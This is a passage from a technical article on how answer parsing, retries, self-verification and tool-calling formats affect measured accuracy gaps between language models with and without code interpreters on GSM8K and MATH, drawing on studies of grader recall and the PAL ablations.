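# Answer parsing, retries and self-checking in comparisons of language models with and without code tools

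## What a comparison with and without a code tool measures

A language model can make arithmetic mistakes when it works through a problem in text. One common remedy is a code interpreter, a program that runs the model's code and returns the output or error message. To see how much this helps, researchers give a model the same mathematics problems under two conditions. In the closed-book arm, the model answers in text only. In the tool arm, it can have code or calculations run for it. The measured gap is accuracy in the tool arm minus accuracy in the closed-book arm.

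The gap between a model's scores with and without a code tool depends on more than how much mathematics the model cannot compute by itself. Besides adding exact arithmetic, the tool changes where the grading script looks for the answer, and the model may see an error and try again, or check its result. These other changes can raise the score without any help from exact arithmetic, and the effort of calling the tool can lower it.

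### One word problem in both arms

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on prompting models to write programs as their solutions, includes a problem about a bakery. The bakers baked 200 loaves, sold 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then took back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. The task is to find how many loaves were left, which is 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74.

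In the closed-book arm, the prompt contains a few worked examples in ordinary sentences, followed by the new question. The model writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. In the printed example, it adds 93 and 39 to get 132, subtracts that from 200, also subtracts the 6 returned loaves, and ends with "The answer is 62." A grading script then finds the final answer in the output, for instance by taking the number after a fixed phrase. This step is called answer extraction. The script compares 62 with the reference answer and marks the problem wrong. The model does not receive the result or get a second attempt.

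The prompts differ between the two arms because the tool arm's worked examples are programs. The model writes a program that names the quantities in the problem (such as loaves baked, sold and returned) and gives an expression for the answer without calculating its value. The interpreter runs the program, and the grading script reads the output instead of searching the model's prose for an answer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the interpreter ran the program once and sent nothing back to the model.

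Later tool arms add a loop at this point, in which the model receives its program's output and can revise the program. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a version of GPT-4 that works this way in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*. If its bakery program contains a misspelled variable name, the interpreter returns an error message, and the model corrects the name and runs the program again. If the program prints −62 loaves, the model can recognize that the answer is impossible. Both are visible failures. But a program that wrongly subtracts the returned loaves prints 62 and stops. This is a silent error, a wrong result with no sign of failure, so nothing in the output prompts the model to revise the program.

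The model can still check its answer by running more code. Adding the 132 loaves sold to the answer of 62 gives 194, but 206 loaves were baked or returned, so this check would reveal the mistake. A check that repeated the same misreading would compute 62 + 132 + 6 = 200, which matches the 200 loaves baked, and the wrong answer would pass.

But every sum in that closed-book answer is correct. The model's mistake was to subtract the returned loaves instead of adding them, and an interpreter given 200 − 132 − 6 would also print 62. If the tool arm solves this problem, the measured gap grows by one problem, but not because of exact arithmetic. Giving the returned loaves their own variable may have made the right sign more likely, or the tool arm may have been lucky. We can't tell which from the final scores.

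### GSM8K and MATH, and why their answer formats matter

Two datasets supply much of the evidence. One is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems like the bakery one, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) gives the exact split as 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Every answer is a single number, which follows the marker "####" in the reference solution, so grading by script is about as easy as it can be.

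MATH is harder to solve and harder to grade. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected its 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and set aside 5,000 for testing (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). The problems span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. An answer can be a fraction, a polynomial or a matrix. Reference solutions put it inside the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, and the grading script compares the contents of the model's box and the reference box after normalizing them. The script ignores spaces, accepts 0.5 for 1/2, accepts answers with or without units, and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order. Hendrycks and colleagues believed that these rules covered nearly all the ways in which two correct answers can differ in form.

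Models with and without a code tool tend to give their answers in different forms, which complicates the comparison. A model writing prose will typeset two thirds as a fraction, while a Python program that divides 2 by 3 prints 0.6666666666666666. A grading script may accept one and reject the other, and a correct answer that it marks wrong is a false negative. The number of false negatives depends on small details of the script. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a paper on text generation, instructs the model to end with "The final answer is" and captures what follows with a search pattern that stops at the first full stop. As printed, the pattern would read 3.5 as 3. A script that reads a program's output as a number would not make that mistake. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) chose one variant of the GSM8K test for its better parsing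 rules, and applied both a strict and a flexible extraction method.

False negatives matter more as scores rise. *RIMO* (2025) reported that frontier models score above 95% on GSM8K and above 90% on MATH. If a model scores 95% without a code tool, adding one can raise its score by at most five points. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that just under 2% of GSM8K problems contain errors serious enough to make them unusable, and a few misread answers could account for much of the remaining gap.

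Older closed-book scores also need checking for calculator use. For the 2021 GSM8K baseline, Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to write annotations such as `<<48/2=24>>`, and at test time a calculator supplied the result after the equals sign. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) tested models on GSM8K without a calculator. Under the definitions used here, the 2021 baseline is a tool arm and the 2022 test is a closed-book arm, although both appear in the literature as plain GSM8K results.

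### Four sources of the gap, and two further differences

People usually attribute the gain from a code tool to exact execution, in which the model writes the right operations and the interpreter carries them out without slips. The 2021 calculator is close to a pure case because it supplied little besides correct results. If an expression threw an error, the system skipped the annotation and the model continued writing without seeing an error message.

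Answer extraction contributes to the measured difference whenever both arms reach the right answer but the script recognizes it in only one. The effect can be large. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) compared search agents before and after reinforcement learning and divided the improvement among four roles, one of which was writing out the final answer. For one 7-billion-parameter model, that role accounted for 38% of the improvement under strict matching but −5% under lenient scoring, so what had looked like better answers was mostly better formatting. These agents answered factual questions from retrieved passages, so the effect may differ in size for mathematics, but strict string matching works the same way there.

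A retry is another attempt at the same problem after seeing the outcome of an earlier one. The looped tool arm allows retries with almost no extra setup, because the model can see when its code crashes. A mistake in a written solution produces no error message, and in the usual closed-book arm the first answer is final.

Self-verification, the model's own check of its answer, can happen in either arm, in words or by running code. The arms differ in self-verification when the prompt asks for it in only one of them, or when code makes the check more reliable. A failed check can also lead to a retry. Zhou and colleagues prompted the model to verify its answer with the interpreter and, if the check came out false, to revise its solution and check again. How much of the gap between the arms counts as computational depends partly on whether running such a check is itself computation, which is a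 theoretical question.

A tool arm with several turns may use more tokens and more attempts than a closed-book arm with one, and extra samples alone can improve results a lot. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions per problem from a 6-billion-parameter model, let a second trained model pick the best, and slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Both had the calculator, so it cannot explain the difference. Giving both arms the same number of attempts, samples or tokens removes this problem in principle, but one has to choose which to match. Matching tokens is a different experiment from matching attempts, because tool access can change how many tokens a model uses. According to *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), it raised average token use by up to about 35% for 4-billion-parameter models, while 30-billion-parameter models often used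 fewer tokens with the tool than without it. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) similarly notes that tool calls on mathematical tasks may shorten the reasoning without improving the answer.

The last difference puts the tool at a disadvantage. To call a tool, the model usually has to write a message in a fixed format, wait for the result and fit it into its reasoning. It can fail at any of these steps on a problem it would have solved in plain prose. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models a calculator on GSM8K problems, most of them with distracting text added. GPT-4.1-mini scored 76.60% with the calculator and 90.72% without. The distractors are unlikely to be the main cause, because the gap was even larger on the base problems, where the scores were 75.40% and 93.20%. The paper estimates that the calculator's results raised accuracy, but by less than the calling format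 lowered it. A model can therefore score lower with a tool even when exact execution helps it.

### Why a source's share depends on the order

One way to make the question exact is to treat each source as a switch that is on (1) or off (0). Let A(e, x, r, v) be accuracy with exact execution e, the tool arm's way of extracting answers x, retries r and self-verification v. With budget and calling format held fixed, the measured gap is

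A(1, 1, 1, 1) − A(0, 0, 0, 0).

That subtraction uses two of the sixteen possible settings. Knowing how much of the gap belongs to execution requires some of the other fourteen, and even then there may be no single answer. Here is an invented example with only two switches:

| Invented accuracies | No retries | Retries |
|---|---|---|
| **No execution** | 60% | 62% |
| **Execution** | 68% | 78% |

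The gap is 18 points, from 60 to 78. Adding code execution first raises the score by 8 points, to 68, and adding retries then raises it by 10. Adding retries first raises the score by 2 points, to 62, and adding execution then raises it by 16. The effect of execution is therefore 8 or 16 points depending on the order, even though the four scores are the same and have no measurement error.

The discrepancy of 8 points is the interaction between the switches, 78 − 68 − 62 + 60. A positive interaction is plausible for code tools, because without retries the model fails any problem on which its program crashes, and without execution a second attempt has no error message to use. Other pairs of switches could overlap instead. For example, a careful check in words might catch the same multiplication slip that an interpreter would have prevented, so each would add less when the other is present.

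Some researchers handle this by averaging over every order in which the switches could go on. The result is called the Shapley value, after a method in game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. For switch i among n switches it is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ A(S ∪ {i}) − A(S) ],

where S runs over every set of switches that leaves i out, |S| is the number of switches in S, and A(S) is accuracy with exactly those switches on. The fraction is the share of orders in which the switches in S come before i and the rest come after. In the invented example execution gets (8 + 16)/2 = 12 points and retries get (10 + 2)/2 = 6, which add up to 18. This is a fair division of credit, but 12 is not the effect of any change that somebody could actually make to the system.

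Zhang and colleagues split their gap into three shares by moving from plain reasoning to the full tool arm in three fixed steps. The shares sum exactly to the total, as they would with the steps in any order, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the order didn't affect the shares, which could be quite different in another order.

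It is less clear how large interactions are in real systems. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components of a language-model agent, including tool use. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, adding a structured-reasoning prompt to the tool alone lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's word-overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.068. Adding the same prompt when planning and reflection were already on raised the score by 0.094. These results come from one run on 100 questions, and none of the twenty largest reversals of this kind remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A statistical model without interactions explained about 92% of the variance in the 32 scores. This is probably weaker evidence of small interactions than it seems, because most of the variance comes from the difference between having the tool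 (average 0.204) and not having it (0.043).

Liu also acknowledges that the tool component included the command for submitting a final answer, so the configurations without the tool lacked that command. Some of the effect that the analysis attributes to tool use may therefore come from answer extraction. Averaging over orders cannot separate the two because they were always switched on and off together.

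A comparison also needs to define what it means for the code tool to be "off". *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares several ways of intervening on one agent in a team. In two team layouts, removing the coding agent lowered the success rate by 0.62 and 0.64, whereas improving its prompt raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. To turn a code tool off, an experimenter can forbid code, let the model write code and predict the output itself, or supply a no-op tool, which accepts the call and returns only a placeholder. The measured value of exact execution can depend on which of these baselines is used.

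### The claim that the gap has to support

A confound is a difference between the two arms, other than the one under study, that also changes the score. Which differences are confounds depends on the claim. Somebody choosing between two products cares about the whole 18-point gap in the invented example, because retries are part of what the better product does. The claim here is narrower, that the gap shows what the network cannot compute unaided. For that claim, a more forgiving answer parser and extra attempts that the closed-book arm could also have had are confounds, because their effects can be mistaken for computational help. Points lost to the calling format are also a confound, but they hide computational help.

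The 8-point difference in the example is between two systems with a single attempt each, and the 16-point difference is between two systems with retries. Either is a fairer estimate of what execution adds than the 18-point difference, because the systems compared differ in execution but not in retries. Neither fully establishes that the network cannot reach the right answer without execution. A wrong answer in one sample shows that the network failed that time, and it might succeed with more tokens or another sample.

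The gap is also a net figure, equal to the share of problems that only the tool arm solves minus the share that only the closed-book arm solves, so a gap of zero could mean ten points gained and ten lost. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a study of models that can crop and enlarge images, splits both shares according to whether the model called the tool. This allows for gains and losses on problems where the model had the tool but didn't use it. In mathematics, such a gain would count toward the measured gap even though no code ran.

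## Regrading the same answers with different parsers

Grading the same model outputs again with a different script shows how much of a score depends on answer extraction. Since the outputs are fixed, any change in the score comes from the grading. The main studies of this kind cover answers written in text, so they show how many points a closed-book arm can lose in grading. Whether a tool arm loses fewer depends on what its programs print and whether its tool calls succeed.

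### Finding, parsing and comparing an answer

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, used to run a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its mathematics test had 1,324 problems, all from the hardest of MATH's five levels. In February 2025 the company regraded all 3,751 models ever submitted because users had reported that correct answers were marked wrong. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the old grading script worked and where it failed.

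Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the model had to end its solution the way they did, with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The script looked for that ending, converted the answer into a symbolic expression with SymPy (a Python algebra library), and compared it with the reference.

The script often failed to find the answer. One model ended by writing that the sum of an infinite geometric series was 7/9, and another put 5 in a box and added the word "cars". A human grader could easily grade either answer, but the script had nothing to grade because it found no sentence in the required form.

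The old script could fail to parse even a clearly stated answer. It extracted nothing from "100%", a matrix, or a union of two intervals. It could also extract only part of an answer, which is arguably worse. One model gave the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 in exactly the required sentence, and the script kept only the 0.

When comparing answers, the old script treated 0.333333 and 1/3 as different. It did the same with "k = 1" and 1, and with 7√(1/2) and 7√0.5.

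The replacement, Math-Verify, parses and compares answers more tolerantly, and Hugging Face reports that it fixes all of these cases. (One printed example shows it reading 4 from a box that contains 41, which is probably a typo.) With the new grader, models got credit for 61 more problems on average, a rise of 4.66 points. Since 4.66% of the 1,324 problems is 61.7, the company probably rounded down.

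The gains behind this average varied widely by subject and model. Algebra scores rose by 8.27 points and prealgebra scores by 6.93, which Hugging Face attributes to answers in the form of sets and matrices. Some models gained nearly 90 points on these subjects. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled. The DeepSeek models typically put their answers in `\boxed{}`, as MATH's reference solutions do, but the old script couldn't extract boxed answers. If the new scores are right, the old script recognized little more than a third of these models' correct answers.

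A score that mixes format-following with mathematics is a poor guide to what a network can compute. Following a format is a real skill, and the DeepSeek models did not follow the required ending despite seeing five examples of it. But if the same models had printed their answers from a program and the grader had read the printout, their scores could have almost tripled even if the interpreter had done no arithmetic.

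### How many correct answers do graders reject?

The leaderboard study compares two scripts with each other. Finding out how many correct answers a script misses requires an independent check of which answers are correct. The script's recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both for three widely used graders. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 answers from several models, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the reference. GPT-4o agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The recall figures below are for answers from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column is the unweighted average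 of the other four.

| Grader | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Precision was 0.99 or higher everywhere, so these graders almost never accept a wrong answer, but they do reject a fair number of correct ones. The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86%, matches only the string-matching grader, which misses about 14% of correct answers. The two graders that interpret mathematical notation miss about 7 or 8%.

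Some of the answers marked wrong seem to be correct but written in a different form from the reference. One answer was 45° where the reference had π/4. Another was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference had the binomial coefficient n choose 4.

Huang and colleagues also found that recall falls as models get stronger. They attribute this to harder problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers are more difficult to grade. If code lets a model solve problems with complicated answers, the grader may reject more of the tool arm's newly correct answers, and the measured gap would then understate the gain from code.

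Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *TinyV*. They generated four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems and graded them with a rule-based script called Prime Verifier. The script rejected 226,000 answers that contained a box. Two other language models then regraded these answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this test, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. The authors checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

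This is over 38% of the rejected responses, although the abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so the script accepted at most about 774,000. If nearly all of those were correct, the model gave about 861,000 correct answers and the script missed 87,000 of them, or 10%, for a recall of roughly 0.90, in line with the table above. The share of rejections that are mistaken is high because the model was usually right, which left few wrong answers to reject.

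These answers were all boxed, so the script could find them, and the failures must have come from parsing or comparison. Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting, such as missing spaces, came second, and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality, came third.

### Failure rates vary by model

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) show in *BERT-as-a-Judge* that parsing misses a larger share of correct answers from some models than from others, so even a recall of 0.90 can distort a comparison between models. They ran 36 openly available models on 15 tasks, five of them mathematics with free-form answers, and asked for "Final answer: [answer]" at the end. A search pattern found the answer and Math-Verify compared it. As ground truth, they used another language model's labels, which agreed with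 97.5% of 3,212 human judgments.

On mathematics, more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's outputs had no answer that the pattern could find. For Qwen-3 32B it was around 20%. The study also reports how many points of accuracy each model lost, and at which stage:

| Model | Points lost | Because no answer was found | Because the answer didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
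| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 15.2 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 10.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |

The largest Llama model lost nearly six times as many points as the 8-billion-parameter version. It fell about 13 places in the mathematics ranking of the 36 models, while the smaller one rose about 4. Although bigger models usually formatted their answers better, assuming that errors shrink with size would not have corrected for this.

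An output in which the parser finds no answer may be a false negative or simply wrong. Llama-3 70B lost 29 points from such outputs, which made up over 60% of its total, so about half of them contained a correct answer. Qwen-3 32B lost only 2.6 points from about 20% of its outputs, so most of those would have been wrong under any grader. One likely reason is that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, which could cut them off before the final answer. A tool arm that shortened the working would hit the cap less often, and this gain from using fewer tokens would look like better answer extraction.

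Agreement also varied by benchmark. Averaged over models, the script's verdicts matched the labels on 94.4% of GSM8K answers but only 73.3% of MATH answers, which is consistent with the benchmarks' different answer formats.

A score can depend on how the grading library is configured, as well as on which library is used. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an audit of four configurations of common mathematics graders. The auditors rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. The auditors created these rewrites deliberately rather than taking them from model answers, so disagreement in ordinary use is probably smaller.

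### One set of outputs, three scores

The most extreme example is a May 2026 blog post, *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, which graded the same Qwen3 outputs with three scorers. The models answered each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, eight times. The post also used the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, an American high-school competition in which every answer is an integer. Scorer A looks for a last line starting with "Answer:" and compares strings after some clean-up. Scorer B does the same but falls back on the contents of a box. Scorer C, Math-Verify, finds boxed answers and compares them as mathematics.

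| Model and test | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

The prompt asked for the "Answer:" line, but the Qwen3 models were trained to put their answers in a box. They often wrote only the box, so scorer A found no answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, reading the boxed answers recovered 59.6 points. Accepting mathematically equivalent answers, such as 2√2 for √8 or 0.5 for 1/2, recovered another 18.2.

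On the AIME, the last step added only a few points, because little can go wrong once a script has found an integer. This suggests that on tests with integer answers, the comparison method matters far less than on other tests, but where the script looks for the answer matters at least as much.

Nobody labelled these outputs by hand, so Scorer C's grades aren't necessarily correct. The post lists as a success that Scorer C accepted x² − 2x + 1 when the reference answer was (x − 1)². If the problem had asked the model to factor the expression, that answer would only have repeated the question. A scorer that recognizes more equivalent expressions can therefore accept answers it should reject.

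A second result in the post bears more directly on code tools. Its authors had trained Qwen3 models to reason more briefly, and as a side effect the models dropped much of the typesetting from their answers and often gave a bare "Answer:" line with no box. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under scorer A, a gain of about 66 points, but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under scorer C, a loss of about 3. Most of the apparent loss was also due to grading, because the trained model recovered 3.23 points when the authors let Math-Verify read the "Answer:" line as well.

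Using the same grader for both models didn't make that comparison fair, because the training had changed the form of the answers and each grader handled one form better than the other. Giving a model a code tool can also change the form of its answers.

### What unequal recall does to a measured gap

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Then

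observed accuracy = true accuracy × recall + (1 − true accuracy) × false-positive rate.

Suppose that both arms solve 60% of the problems and that the grader never accepts a wrong answer. If the grader's recall is 0.90 in the closed-book arm, that arm's observed accuracy is 0.60 × 0.90 = 54.0%. If its recall is 0.99 in the tool arm, observed accuracy there is 0.60 × 0.99 = 59.4%. The measured gap is 5.4 points even though the arms don't differ in ability.

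The gap caused by parsing grows as models become more accurate. If true accuracy is 90% in both arms, the same two parser recalls, 90% and 99%, produce measured accuracies of 81.0% and 89.1%, a gap of 8.1 points. A perfect tool could raise true accuracy by only 10 points.

When the arms do differ in ability, the two effects add up. Write a for true accuracy and r for recall, with T for the tool arm and C for the closed-book arm. Without false positives, the measured gap is

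a_T r_T − a_C r_C = r_T (a_T − a_C) + a_C (r_T − r_C).

The first term on the right is the real improvement, slightly reduced by imperfect grading. The second comes entirely from grading. If the tool raises true accuracy from 60% to 70% and the recalls are as before, the terms are 9.9 and 5.4 points, so a real gain of 10 points appears as 15.3.

Leaving out false positives is reasonable for the rule-based graders that Huang and colleagues tested. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so observed accuracy also equals true accuracy × recall ÷ precision. With a precision of 0.99, false positives raise the observed score by about 1% of its value, or about half a percentage point on a score of 54%. Leaving them out would be a mistake when a language model does the grading. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one such grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500.

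A recall of 0.90 is well within what the audits found for text answers. The figure of 0.99 is a guess for a tool arm whose programs print clean numbers. But if the answers are clean numbers, recall in the closed-book arm should be higher too, as long as the script finds them. A nine-point difference in recall is therefore most plausible when the grader reads the two arms' answers from different places, or when the arms write the same answer in different forms.

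### Does program output avoid these failures?

When the grading script reads the program's output directly, as in *PAL*, it parses the bakery program's printed 74 as the integer 74, which matches the reference answer. This prevents most parsing errors on GSM8K.

Fractions are less safe, because a program usually prints them as decimals, and the leaderboard's old script would have marked 0.333333 wrong when the correct answer was 1/3. Even whole numbers can fail to match, because Python prints 148/2 as 74.0, which is a different string from "74". A program that takes the square root of 8 prints 2.8284271247461903 instead of 2√2. It could use SymPy to keep the root exact, but then it prints `2*sqrt(2)`, which a grader written for typeset mathematics may not recognize.

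Tolerating rounding solves the decimal problem, but it can also let a grader accept wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, one audit found a grader that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. Small slips in large numbers are the sort of error that a closed-book arm makes and an interpreter prevents. Accepting them would raise the closed-book score, so the measured gap would understate the benefit of exact execution.

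A program can also be marked wrong because of its output, even when its method is right. A script may calculate the right value but never print it, which leaves the output empty. An interpreter that works like a notebook displays the value of the last line anyway, so the same program can pass in one set-up and fail in another. A program that solves an equation may return the list `[3]` where the reference is 3, and one that crashes before it prints anything gives no answer. In a looped tool arm the model can fix such programs, so part of the apparent benefit of retries may come from repairing output problems that a closed-book arm never had.

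In many looped tool arms, the grader doesn't read the program's output. The model sees the output and then writes a final answer in prose, which the script has to find, parse and compare just as it would in the closed-book arm. The tool therefore doesn't prevent the script from failing to find the answer. It may even cause errors in the comparison, if the model copies 0.6667 into its box where it would otherwise have written 2/3.

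### Tool calls that the parser rejects

A tool arm with function calls needs one more parser than the closed-book arm. The model writes its tool call as text, and the software that serves the model must recognize the call before it can reach the interpreter. If the software misses the call, it can return an ordinary reply with no tool call and no error message. The logs then look the same as if the model had not written a call.

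Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of function calling. They first set up the server according to the documentation for the wider Qwen2.5 family, and the model scored 0.00 on simple Python functions. They then replaced the adapter, which consists of a template that shows the model how to write a call and a parser that recognizes it. With the same weights, the model scored 0.96.

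In 200 requests, replacing only the template or only the parser produced no recognized calls, while replacing both produced 196. This is an extreme case of the interaction between switches described earlier, because whichever component the experimenter replaced second would seem to produce the whole improvement.

The problem also varied with model size. In a separate test with 100 programming problems, the mismatched server reported no calls from any of five Qwen2.5-Coder models. But the number of outputs containing an apparent call rose from 0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 80 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The server's counts alone would suggest that none of these models tried to use the tool. For a second model family, Qwen3, whose format matched the parser, the parser missed at most 2 calls in 100 at any size.

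In a comparison with and without tools, this failure leaves the model in the tool arm working without tools, but with a longer prompt. The measured gap would then be close to zero, and readers would naturally infer that the model gains nothing from a calculator. It's unclear how often this has happened in mathematics, since the experiments covered programming, function calling and retail customer service. It's also unclear how much it would lower scores. When Wang and Sang repaired the adapter on the 100 programming problems, the number solved rose from 53 to 62, but the increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.093). On 115 retail tasks, the repair raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but the number of tasks solved rose only from 7 to 10.

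The tool arm's score drops when the parser rejects a call. It also drops when the effort of writing in the calling format makes the reasoning worse, which is the effect that Zhang and colleagues estimated. Better software can fix only the rejected calls.

### Extraction failures in each arm

To correct a measured gap for these effects, one would want to know how many correct answers the grader lost in each arm. None of the studies above reports extraction failures separately for a closed-book arm and a tool arm. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because it reports both paired scores and an overall extraction rate.

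The study tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as adding, sorting and finding a median, with freshly generated numbers. Twelve of the models also did the tasks with a calculator and Python. All twelve scored higher with tools, with gains from 1.38 points for GPT-5-nano to 14.83 points for Llama-3.3-70B. The grading script searched first for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "The answer is", then for code blocks, and finally checked the last line. It found an answer in 98.7% of 2.1 million outputs.

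That leaves 1.3% with no answer, pooled over all models, which is close to GPT-5's whole gain, from 97.31% to 99.23%. If GPT-5's closed-book arm had an average failure rate and its tool arm had no failures, extraction alone could explain more than half of the difference. Llama's gain is too large for this explanation unless its failures were far more common than average. The results for Llama-3 70B in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study make that more plausible, but that study used a stricter search pattern, and the much looser one used here should have caught many of those answers.

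The paper also describes the tool arm's errors but doesn't count them. Small models mostly wrote incomplete expressions such as `45 * 67 * 89 *` or picked the wrong tool, such as a calculator for a puzzle that needed a program. The strongest models mostly failed because the logic in their code was wrong. Incomplete expressions and wrong tool choices are interface failures, and they make the tool arm's score underestimate what exact execution could add.

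Formatting may have affected one closed-book score, that of Gemini-2.5-Pro, which gained 8.51 points with tools, the most of any closed model in the comparison. In a separate experiment without tools, Srivastava and colleagues varied this model's reasoning token budget and measured its accuracy and how well it followed instructions. At the smallest budget, accuracy was 90% and instruction following was 87%. Both fell at a middle budget, to 71% and 74%, and recovered at the next budget up, to 89% and 87%. Answers lost to formatting would produce this pattern, but so would empty or truncated outputs. GPT-5, whose instruction-following score was 99% or higher at every setting, had much less to gain from tools.

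## Experiments in which the program runs only once

Gao and colleagues tested PAL in 2022, mostly with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Each program ran only once, so Codex could not retry, and it failed any problem on which its program crashed. Any advantage for PAL must therefore come from exact execution, from writing the solution as a program, or from how the grading script parses the answer.

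### The gap on GSM8K

On GSM8K, Codex solved 65.6% of problems with chain of thought and 72.0% with PAL, averaged over three orderings of the worked examples. The gap of 6.4 points is about 84 problems. Both methods used the same example problems in their prompts, so the gap can't be due to one method having a luckier choice of problems.

The closed-book score is uncertain because it varies by 2.5 points from one table to another, which is at least as large as some of the effects below. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues report 71.8% for PAL and 63.1% for chain of thought, a gap of 8.7 points. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tests a very similar method, also with a single run per program, and reports 71.6% against 63.1% for Codex, a gap of 8.5 points.

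An easier dataset in the same paper suggests that arithmetic doesn't fully explain PAL's lead over chain of thought. AddSub consists of short addition and subtraction problems, such as finding how many roses Mary added to a vase that went from 6 roses to 16. PAL scored 92.5% on it and chain of thought 86.0%, a gap as large as on GSM8K. But Codex scored 90.9% when it answered directly, without working or code. The direct scores come from an earlier paper, so the settings may have differed a little. Most of the AddSub gap therefore seems to come from a poor closed-book prompt.

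### Taking the interpreter away

In one ablation, Gao and colleagues removed the interpreter, so Codex had to write both the program and its result. It solved 23.2% of GSM8K, compared with 19.7% when it answered directly. (The paper's text gives the difference as 4.5 points, but the scores in its table differ by 3.5.) Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that PAL's main benefit comes from the interpreter and not just from a better prompt.

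The ablation shows that writing a program is little use if nobody runs it, but it is a harsh test of what the model can compute. A PAL program for the bakery problem would contain a line such as `loaves_sold = 93 + 39`, but not the result, 132. Without an interpreter, Codex has to get from the program to the final answer, 74, without writing any intermediate results. With chain of thought, it writes down 132 and uses it in the next step. The 48.8-point difference between 23.2% without an interpreter and 72.0% with one therefore combines the benefit of exact arithmetic with the harm of having no written intermediate results. It doesn't estimate how much execution adds to chain of thought, which scores only 6.4 points below PAL with an interpreter.

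Another ablation kept the interpreter but cut the program down to a single expression, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`. Codex then scored 47.8%. The paper describes this as a fall to the level of direct prompting, which is wrong by its own table, since direct prompting scored 19.7%. Together with the previous ablation, this gives a real version of the two-switch example from earlier:

| Codex on GSM8K | Model produces the result | Interpreter produces the result |
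|---|---|---|
| **No written steps** | 19.7% | 47.8% |
| **Steps written as a program** | 23.2% | 72.0% |

Execution adds 28.1 points without written steps and 48.8 points with them. Written steps add 3.5 points without execution and 24.2 with it. Each therefore adds 20.7 points more when combined with the other, and this interaction is more than three times the measured gap between PAL and chain of thought. The conditions don't match perfectly, because a direct answer contains no expression while the one-line program does, but the interaction is far too large for this difference to explain all of it.

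### The wording of the program

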